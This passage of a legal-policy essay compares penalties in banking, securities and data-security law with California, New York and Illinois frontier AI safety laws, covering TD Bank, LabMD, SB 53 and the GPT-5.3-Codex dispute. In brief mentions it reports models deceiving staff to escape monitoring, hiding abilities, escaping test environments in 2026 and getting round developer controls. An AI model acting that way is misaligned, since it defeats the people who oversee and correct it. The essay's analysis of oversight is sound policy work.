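In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that covered failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, failing to file accurate cash reports, and laundering money, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports that the bank's American parent company pleaded guilty only to programme and reporting offences.

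TD kept its compliance spending roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while its assets grew. In their self-assessments, two senior managers listed developing the compliance programme within a "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment. The bank did not monitor cheques, and between 2018 and 2023 it processed more than $300 million for a Ponzi scheme, with nearly half of the transactions made by cheque. It began reporting the scheme only after law enforcement inquired about it. FinCEN also found that the bank failed to identify one money launderer, Da Ying Sze, in more than 500 cash reports covering over $400 million.

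| Sanction | Amount | What it punished |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $1.43 billion | Nearly ten years without an adequate programme |
| Forfeiture | $452 million | Probably the laundering and the inaccurate cash reports |
| FinCEN's civil penalty | $1.3 billion | Programme failures and missing or inaccurate reports |
| Penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | $450 million | An inadequate programme and unsafe or unsound practices |

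*TD Bank pleads guilty and receives $1.8 billion in penalties* (Morgan, 2024) gives the split between fine and forfeiture. *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (del Castillo, 2024) reports that the bank paid about $3.1 billion in all. That is less than the sum of the table because the authorities counted some payments towards more than one sanction. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also objected in its *Consent Order* (2024) that TD had pursued growth without an adequate programme. It capped the size of TD's American banks.

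Monaco said that prosecutors based the criminal fine on each day without an effective programme from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, so it did not depend on how much money criminals had laundered. At $500,000 a day, those 3,591 days give a maximum of almost $1.8 billion, and the fine was about four fifths of that. Forfeiture, by contrast, takes money or property connected with a crime.

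The government could justify most of the penalty without proving any laundering, but it probably would not have asked for so much if criminals had not laundered money through the bank. The Justice Department had never before sought the maximum daily fine from a financial institution, and FinCEN's order found that the failures had caused "actual and material harm" to the financial system.

### Unsafe or unsound banking

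Bank regulators can also act against conduct that breaks no specific rule. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", even if the bank is only about to engage in it. If the bank acts recklessly, they can sometimes impose a daily penalty too.

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". In 1966 John Horne, a regulator of savings banks, described it as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudence whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. Some courts used his description. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published a narrower definition in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect in November. Imprudent conduct now qualifies only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or if continuing it is likely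 to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

Several commenters on the draft objected that a regulator who waits until harm is likely will often act too late, and will miss improbable but very damaging risks. The agencies replied that "likely" need not mean more likely than not, but that harm must be more than merely possible. Under that test, a regulator could hardly act against the developer in the earlier example, whose model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

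The agencies kept a lower threshold for issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal warning that a bank's board must address. They argue that this threshold would have let examiners warn Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 that it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. But a warning does not always change what a bank does. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed that March, about three times as many as similar banks.

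The new definition would also transfer badly to AI because it concerns harm to the bank or to the insurance fund. The OCC found that TD had recklessly engaged in unsafe or unsound practices, according to Compliance Cohort's *OCC Issues Cease and Desist Order Against TD Bank for BSA/AML Deficiencies*, but handling criminals' money can be profitable for a bank until it is detected. A regulator facing the same facts today could still rely on the separate ground that the bank had broken the law. An AI regulator would need a power that covers harm to outsiders, since a dangerous model may be very profitable for its developer.

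### Accounting controls

Since 1977 American securities law has required listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The controls must give "reasonable assurances" that, among other things, staff use the company's money only as management has authorised. The statute defines this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Early drafts of SB 1047 used a similar phrase for AI safety plans, but there is much less experience of preventing models from causing catastrophes than of tracking money.

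In *SEC v. Oracle Corporation* (2012), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company over its Indian subsidiary, where employees had arranged for distributors to hold about $2.2 million off the books. Some of the money went to sham suppliers. The SEC alleged that Oracle had kept inaccurate records and lacked the controls to prevent the secret funds, which created a risk of bribery or embezzlement. It did not allege that anyone had paid a bribe. Oracle settled for $2 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

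The SEC has had less success extending the duty beyond accounting. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed its claim that weak cybersecurity at SolarWinds, another software company, was a failure of internal accounting controls, holding that the statute covers only financial controls. A legislature that wants AI developers to maintain safety controls will therefore have to create that duty expressly.

### Fair notice and the Wyndham case

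Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or "is likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also be one that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Act does not mention data security, but in 2005 the FTC began using it against companies with poor security.

The hotel company Wyndham challenged this power. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, let hotels store card details in readable text, and allowed one hotel's system to use "micros" as both username and password.

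The American constitution does not allow the state to punish people under a law that gives them no fair notice of what it forbids. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in an opinion by Ambro (2015). The court reasoned that civil laws regulating business can be much less precise than criminal laws, and that the FTC's test requires a company to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security. Some cases will be borderline, but a company is not entitled to a rule that eliminates them.

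The court also considered what Wyndham could have learned from the FTC. In 2007 the agency had published a guide that advised against many of the practices it later accused Wyndham of. It had also brought an earlier case against CardSystems, a payment processor, in which every allegation closely resembled one against Wyndham. The court added that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court might find Wyndham's security inadequate.

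A company that has never had an accident cannot learn from one in this way, so a state that wants to penalise AI developers before harm occurs should publish guidance and explain its early complaints in detail. Other developers would then know what to fix. Detailed rules may also need clearer drafting than a broad statute because, according to Ambro, companies are entitled to more certainty when an agency punishes them under its own interpretation of its regulations.

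The court accepted that a practice can be unfair before anyone is injured, though it noted that such claims usually involve harm that has already happened. It decided only that the case could continue, not whether Wyndham's security had been unfair.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a laboratory that tested for cancer. Against company policy, someone had installed the file-sharing application LimeWire on its billing manager's computer. This exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to anyone using the same file-sharing network. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

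An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not proved that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision. They held that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely, as Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC General Prescriptions of Reasonableness in Data Security* explains. They ordered LabMD to maintain, for about twenty years, a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

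In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. Judge Tjoflat assumed that LabMD's practices had been unfair but concluded that no court could enforce a command to be reasonable. If the FTC later accused LabMD of breaching the order by leaving out some measure, *x*, the FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs *x*, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right, so the FTC could not prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge required *x* anyway, the FTC could return to ask for *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up managing the company's security.

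An order's wording matters because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It first obtains an order, and the company risks a penalty only for breaching it. Tjoflat suggested that a narrower order might have survived, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

### What LabMD means for "reasonable" AI safeguards

LabMD does not prevent a legislature from requiring reasonable AI safeguards. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018) read the decision as quite narrow. Courts decide in every negligence case whether someone's past conduct was reasonable, and Wyndham allows a civil statute to use a similar standard. A state could therefore probably penalise a developer whose safeguards were unreasonable if the developer had fair notice.

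The state would have more trouble obtaining an order governing the company's future conduct. In the hypothetical blackout case, a court could order the company to test whether its model can break into a power grid before releasing it, and could easily check compliance. But an order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse" would be too vague to enforce, like the order against LabMD. The LabMD decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so a California court would not have to follow it, but courts generally expect an injunction to specify what the defendant must do.

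In 2019 the FTC began naming specific measures in its orders, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. This works for data security because experts agree on the basics, which change slowly. An order that named today's best tests for dangerous AI abilities might be out of date before the next model is released. If the law makes a developer's own detailed plan binding, a court has something specific to enforce without fixing the tests in place for years.

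The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle than the word "reasonable". When the appeals court suspended the LabMD order in 2016, before its final decision, it said it did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood", according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s Unfairness Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*. The commissioners' approach of multiplying a small chance by a large injury suits catastrophic risk much better, but a legislature that copied the FTC Act's wording into an AI law could not count on judges to adopt that approach.

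### Box-ticking and defensive reporting

Critics say that companies facing penalties for an inadequate programme spend money on whatever satisfies an inspector. The Treasury now makes the same complaint about its own anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to move banks away from a "check-the-box" exercise and towards their most serious risks. Under the proposal, a bank that had properly established a programme would face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to maintain it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. The proposal is evidence of what officials think of the rules, but it does not measure how much effort banks waste.

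TD's case supports part of the critique. Prosecutors said that elements of its programme "appeared adequate on paper", as del Castillo reports. But TD neglected crime because it spent too little on staff and technology, not because it was too busy with paperwork. A regulator that tested whether the programme worked could have found this out much earlier, so the case supports checking results more than it supports reducing checks.

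Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models a bank that the state can fine for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting more and more innocent transactions (defensive reporting), until investigators can no longer pick out the guilty ones. A very large fine can therefore leave investigators with less useful information than a moderate one.

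The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) surveyed 19 banks that had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank, about 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute represents large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. A report can also be useful without a follow-up, because investigators search the whole database. In a 2020 Government Accountability Office survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 percent of staff said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations. Neither survey shows whether the threat of fines has reduced money laundering.

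A flood of reports is less likely in AI, where a handful of companies would report a few serious incidents rather than millions of transactions. Box-ticking is the greater danger, because a developer can promise only tests that its model will pass and then complete them all.

### Whether penalties come before harm

None of these laws requires the state to wait for harm, but in most of the prominent cases something had already gone wrong.

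| Case | What had already happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank | About $3.1 billion in sanctions |
| Oracle | Employees had hidden and misused company money, but the SEC alleged no bribe | $2 million settlement |
| Wyndham | Hackers had stolen card details three times | The court let the FTC's case proceed |
| LabMD | One outside company had downloaded an exposed file | The court struck down the FTC's order |
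| D-Link | Nobody was known to have exploited the flaws | The court dismissed the unfairness claim |

The FTC sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, in 2017 over security flaws in its devices, but did not allege that anyone had broken into a customer's device. The judge found a "mere possibility of injury at best", partly because the flaws dated back to 2011 without any apparent incident, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court Trims FTC Complaint Asserting Deception and Unfairness Claims*. The FTC could still pursue some claims that D-Link had misled customers about security. The case ended in a settlement with no finding of liability, as Cause of Action Institute's *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems Includes No Finding* reports.

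The judge's reasoning would be dangerous if courts applied it to AI catastrophes. Six years without an incident is decent evidence that a camera flaw is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it is almost no evidence against a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster. The Bank Secrecy Act avoids this problem because Congress made lacking a programme a violation in itself, so prosecutors never have to show that laundering was likely. An AI law that makes skipping a test a violation has the same advantage.

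Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, because scandals attract publicity while bank examiners raise many problems in private, so early intervention that works may never become public. But an earlier penalty did not reform TD. In 2013 FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity connected with another Ponzi scheme, which it blamed partly on poor training. The failures behind the 2024 case had already begun by then and continued for another decade.

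## Penalties for breaking a safety plan the developer wrote

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to write and publish a safety plan but leave most of its contents to the developer, whereas American law sets out what a bank's anti-money-laundering programme must contain. The state can penalise the developer for failing to publish the plan, lying about it or not following it, even if nobody is hurt.

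SB 53 draws the line close to where Anthropic wanted it in 2024, between ignoring a plan and following a weak one.

### The clauses of SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan covering ten topics. Besides the tests and safeguards described earlier, the plan must cover how the company draws on national and international standards, how it responds to safety incidents, when it will revise the plan, and how management makes sure staff carry it out.

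The section requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each topic. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, confirms that the bill sets no particular standards. A developer must explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risk, so it might comply on some topics by admitting that it does very little.

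The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its plan. This makes a skipped test harder to hide. In the invented blackout case, an outsider could compare the plan with the report and notice that the power-grid test was missing. To hide the omission, the company would have to write a misleading report, which is a separate violation.

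Developers can black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can still ask for it.

Section 22757.15 contains the penalties. The company in the invented case could commit each of the four breaches it lists.

| Breach | How the company could commit it |
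|---|---|
| Failing to publish or submit a required document | It releases the model without a summary of its risk assessments |
| Making a false or misleading statement | It announces that the model passed a test that never took place |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The model deceives staff to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk, and the company keeps quiet |
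| Failing to comply with its own plan | The manager drops the promised test |

The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, but the California Legislature did not define what counts as one. If a plan promises 20 tests and the company runs none, a court might count one violation or 20. American courts have counted both ways under other safety laws, as the fertiliser-plant and juicer cases show.

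Because only the attorney general can sue, a breach goes unpunished if that office is busy or unconvinced.

A statement does not break the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim that a quick check would have disproved gets no protection. The exception covers only statements. A company might announce, with good reason to believe it, that it ran every promised test when one laboratory never finished its work. It would have a defence to the charge of misleading the public, but it may still owe a penalty for the unfinished test.

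The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model, but has sold almost nothing, does not count as a large frontier developer, so it cannot owe this penalty.

### What changed in the summer of 2025

SB 53 was tougher two months before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists many of the changes and attributes them to the opposition's concerns. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the July draft and the amendments the committee wanted then.

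| | Drafts of summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
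| Independent audits of compliance with the plan | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the smaller penalty. If thieves copy a model's weights, the state should ideally find out before they use the copy. Under the final law, the developer can generally stay silent until somebody is hurt, when a report does little to prevent the harm. The final wording on loss of control also doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was injured. The July wording might have covered it, if a court had agreed that breaking into the company's systems damaged its property rights.

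Some of the changes made the law stricter. The July draft required developers to write, implement and publish a plan, and the final law explicitly adds that they must comply with it. The final law also forbids large developers from misleading the public about their compliance, while the July draft banned only false statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. But the July draft required the plan to describe testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", and the final section omits that phrase, so developers' commitments can be less precise.

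### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar bargain. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. It also replaced New York's own test for which developers count as large with California's revenue threshold.

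New York kept one much stricter rule, which requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The opening of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also declares that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Such a declaration of purpose does not normally create a duty by itself, but a judge might use it to interpret an unclear clause elsewhere in the act.

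New York has also committed more people and money to enforcing its law. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement when the act takes effect in January. The unit will also provide technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, but it was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

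New York has budgeted a further $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian-language article *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules. It might use them to require more detail in safety plans than the statute does, if the courts accept that it has the authority.

Illinois went furthest in checking whether developers comply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

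| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer with customers in all three states could in principle owe each state a penalty for the same skipped test, up to $3 million in total for a first violation.

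An auditor would probably have caught the skipped test in the hypothetical case, because the developer had promised a test in its plan and would have had no results to show. But the Illinois audit compares a developer's conduct with its own standards, so an auditor would have nothing to report if the developer followed a poor plan.

These laws currently affect only the handful of models that exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a consensus is emerging around published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

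### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety plan by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute.

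OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Its safety plan required safeguards for models at that level, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. It said the plan required the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

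If the Midas Project reads the plan correctly, an investigator need only check whether the safeguards existed, because OpenAI rated the model high. On OpenAI's reading, a court would also have to decide how autonomous the model was, which the company has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general would therefore face the same disagreement between experts that the LabMD judges foresaw with a duty to be reasonable.

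SB 53 does not specify how to resolve an ambiguous plan. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would favour the state. They are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. The usual reason is that a company deserves fair notice of what the state forbids, but that reason is much weaker here because OpenAI wrote the rule. Letting companies escape penalties because their plans are unclear would also give them a reason to write unclear plans.

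Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the plan ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted a breach nor updated the plan before the release. If OpenAI had made the link to autonomy explicit in January, the Midas Project would have had to argue only about the model's autonomy.

California's attorney general has not publicly resolved the dispute. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In October, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and said the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. No penalty or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public. According to the Los Angeles Times,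 the state's November suit against OpenAI centres on the Hugging Face attack instead.

The silence may mean that investigators accepted OpenAI's reading, or that they are still investigating. Either way, other developers have learned nothing official about how closely they must follow an ambiguous promise.

### Vague plans and weaker ones

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any safety plan and change it when it wants, as long as it follows the current version and does not lie about it.

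A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to keep its plan vague. Suppose one developer promises that outside specialists will spend six weeks trying to make every new model attack a simulated power grid, while another promises to "assess cyber risks as appropriate". If both release a model after two days of casual testing, the first has plainly broken its plan. To penalise the second, the attorney general would have to prove that two days was inappropriate, and the plan sets no standard for judging that. The first developer faces the greater legal risk even though its promise was more useful.

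The law limits vagueness a little. A developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document, so skipping one of the ten required topics would be a violation. A plan with a thin paragraph on each topic would probably comply, though no court has ruled on this yet.

SB 53 also lets a company start with a precise plan and loosen it at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval, and the section sets no test for a good justification. The company in the invented case could have deleted the power-grid test from its plan on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and explained the deletion almost a month later. The risk and the grievance of the families of the dead would have been the same, but the company would not have broken its plan. Its report on the release would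 still have had to be truthful about the assessments it had made.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop even if its competitors did not. The organisers of a public statement calling the company unsafe cited that decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Such a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when a company most wants to drop it. If the commitments were part of the plan that SB 53 makes binding, the law required Anthropic only to publish the revised plan and give a reason. Anthropic did not have to do either under SB 53 if the commitments appeared only in a separate voluntary policy.

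A developer can exploit the difference between the two kinds of document by putting its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its minimal ones in the legal plan. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both, so the developer could not lie in the voluntary policy, but it would not be lying if it made a promise honestly and later abandoned it.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute with securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison explains why legislators might tolerate a bad plan that is honestly described. But people whose local power grid is vulnerable cannot avoid the risk from a developer's weak plan in the way that investors can refuse to buy a company's shares if they dislike its prospectus.

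### Why legislators might still let companies write the plan

Supporters of these laws argue that if states wrote the tests themselves, they would often get them wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also argues that the three states' laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

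*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a longer-term argument for SB 53. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious danger if they act late. SB 53 is meant to resolve this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, officials check their claims, and later laws can draw on the results. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the group that first recommended this approach to California, so the report is partly a defence of his own proposal.

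The argument depends on how detailed the plans are. If ten developers publish detailed tests, the state can see which ones find dangerous abilities and eventually require every developer to run them. It would learn very little from vague plans. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still has to decide how detailed the plans should be.

Anthropic (2025) gave a more commercial reason when it endorsed SB 53. Several large developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but competition might tempt them to cut back on safety and disclosure. A law binding all of them would remove some of that temptation. It is awkward for this argument that five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic itself dropped promises it did not want to be alone in keeping. SB 53 stops developers from gaining an advantage through secrecy or broken promises, but they can still gain one by promising less.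 In its endorsement, Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards, which would narrow that gap.

The laws seem to influence what companies write. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. Evidence about the laws' effect on what companies do is harder to find and less encouraging. SB 53 already required plans for managing the risks of internal use when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in 2026. Having a plan was clearly not enough to prevent these escapes, though there might have been more without the plans.

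OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger security to stop models from getting round a developer's own controls. Under such an amendment, the state would set the duty, so a company could not remove it by revising its plan.

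### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could override all of these state laws with a federal one, a power called pre-emption, but it has declined so far. In 2025 the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1, and supporters withdrew a second from the annual defence bill, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. In it, he directed the federal attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so it only works if the administration wins in court or cuts off money. As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of having done either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating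 AI* (2026).

That month two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override certain state laws on AI development for three years and adopt much of the states' approach to frontier models nationally, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). It has not passed. SB 53 leaves room for such a federal standard, because California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict and are intended to reduce catastrophic risk.

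The federal approach is mostly voluntary for now. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, gives the example of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with the president in September 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

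A court could not penalise a developer just for missing that deadline. But if a large frontier developer falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, California could argue that the developer had misled the public about its management of catastrophic risk, and seek a penalty under SB 53.

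## Penalties for falling short of standards the state sets

Under SB 53, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A state can remove that option by setting minimum standards and penalising any developer that falls below them, whatever the developer has promised. The European Union gained the power to do this in August 2026, and California's government recommended it in November. The main objection is that nobody knows enough about AI safety to write the standards. Anthropic made this argument most fully in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047.

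### Anthropic's case against fixed standards

The draft Anthropic criticised required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. It also required developers to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. Anthropic conceded that suing companies over inadequate plans might make sense in a mature industry with known best practices, but argued that finding those practices in AI safety was still original scientific research.

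Anthropic's main evidence was its own experience. Senior staff, including the chief executive, spent months drafting its voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic thought an official who had never built a frontier model was unlikely to do better. It saw a substantial risk that the state would enforce measures that did not work and lock the industry into them. It also worried that a new agency with a broad, vague mandate might pursue its own political agenda.

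A bad standard can discourage better safety testing as well as waste money. Suppose a state had required developers in 2024 to test for dangerous hacking ability with a written exam. Two years later, the danger came from models that worked unsupervised and broke into real systems. A developer would have faced no penalty if its model did poorly on the exam, but would have broken the law by replacing the exam with six weeks of simulated attacks. Every developer would also have shared the exam's blind spots, whereas ten companies using different methods might together have found the danger.

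Anthropic proposed an alternative in three parts:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would enforce only honesty and transparency.
3. If a catastrophe happened and a plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

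Anthropic called the third part the core of its proposal. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help plan an attack, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

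In the letter's detailed amendments, Anthropic also accepted action against developers that ignored their plans or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Its objection was therefore to the state deciding, before anything had gone wrong, that a plan was not good enough.

Anthropic thought its approach would also appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Developers who shared that doubt could decline to guard against one "at their own peril". But in the invented blackout case, most of the peril falls on people who never chose to take it. Liability also deters these developers least, because managers who think a catastrophe is impossible do not expect to pay for one.

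### The August letter and its timetable

After legislators narrowed the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom with a more favourable view, though some of its worries remained. The Government Operations Agency could still write binding rules for auditors, and auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic's best guess was that this would not bring back needless pre-harm enforcement, but it was concerned because the wording was ambiguous.

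Anthropic also described the dilemma between regulating too early and too late that Ziosi and colleagues later set out in *Trust but Verify*. Anthropic proposed adaptable regulation, such as requiring a safety process without specifying what it contains. It said prescriptive rules often worked in mature industries such as aerospace and cars, and might make more sense for AI later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", when best practices were better established.

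Two to three years from August 2024 is August 2026 to August 2027. In the same letter, Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years. By its own estimates, such misuse could therefore have become possible a year or more before anyone knew how to write the rules.

Anthropic also admitted that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 currently leaves a developer with a weak plan in roughly that position. In its letter, Anthropic suggested stronger incentives, including liability for catastrophes and regulation through insurance.

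### Requiring a process without fixing its content

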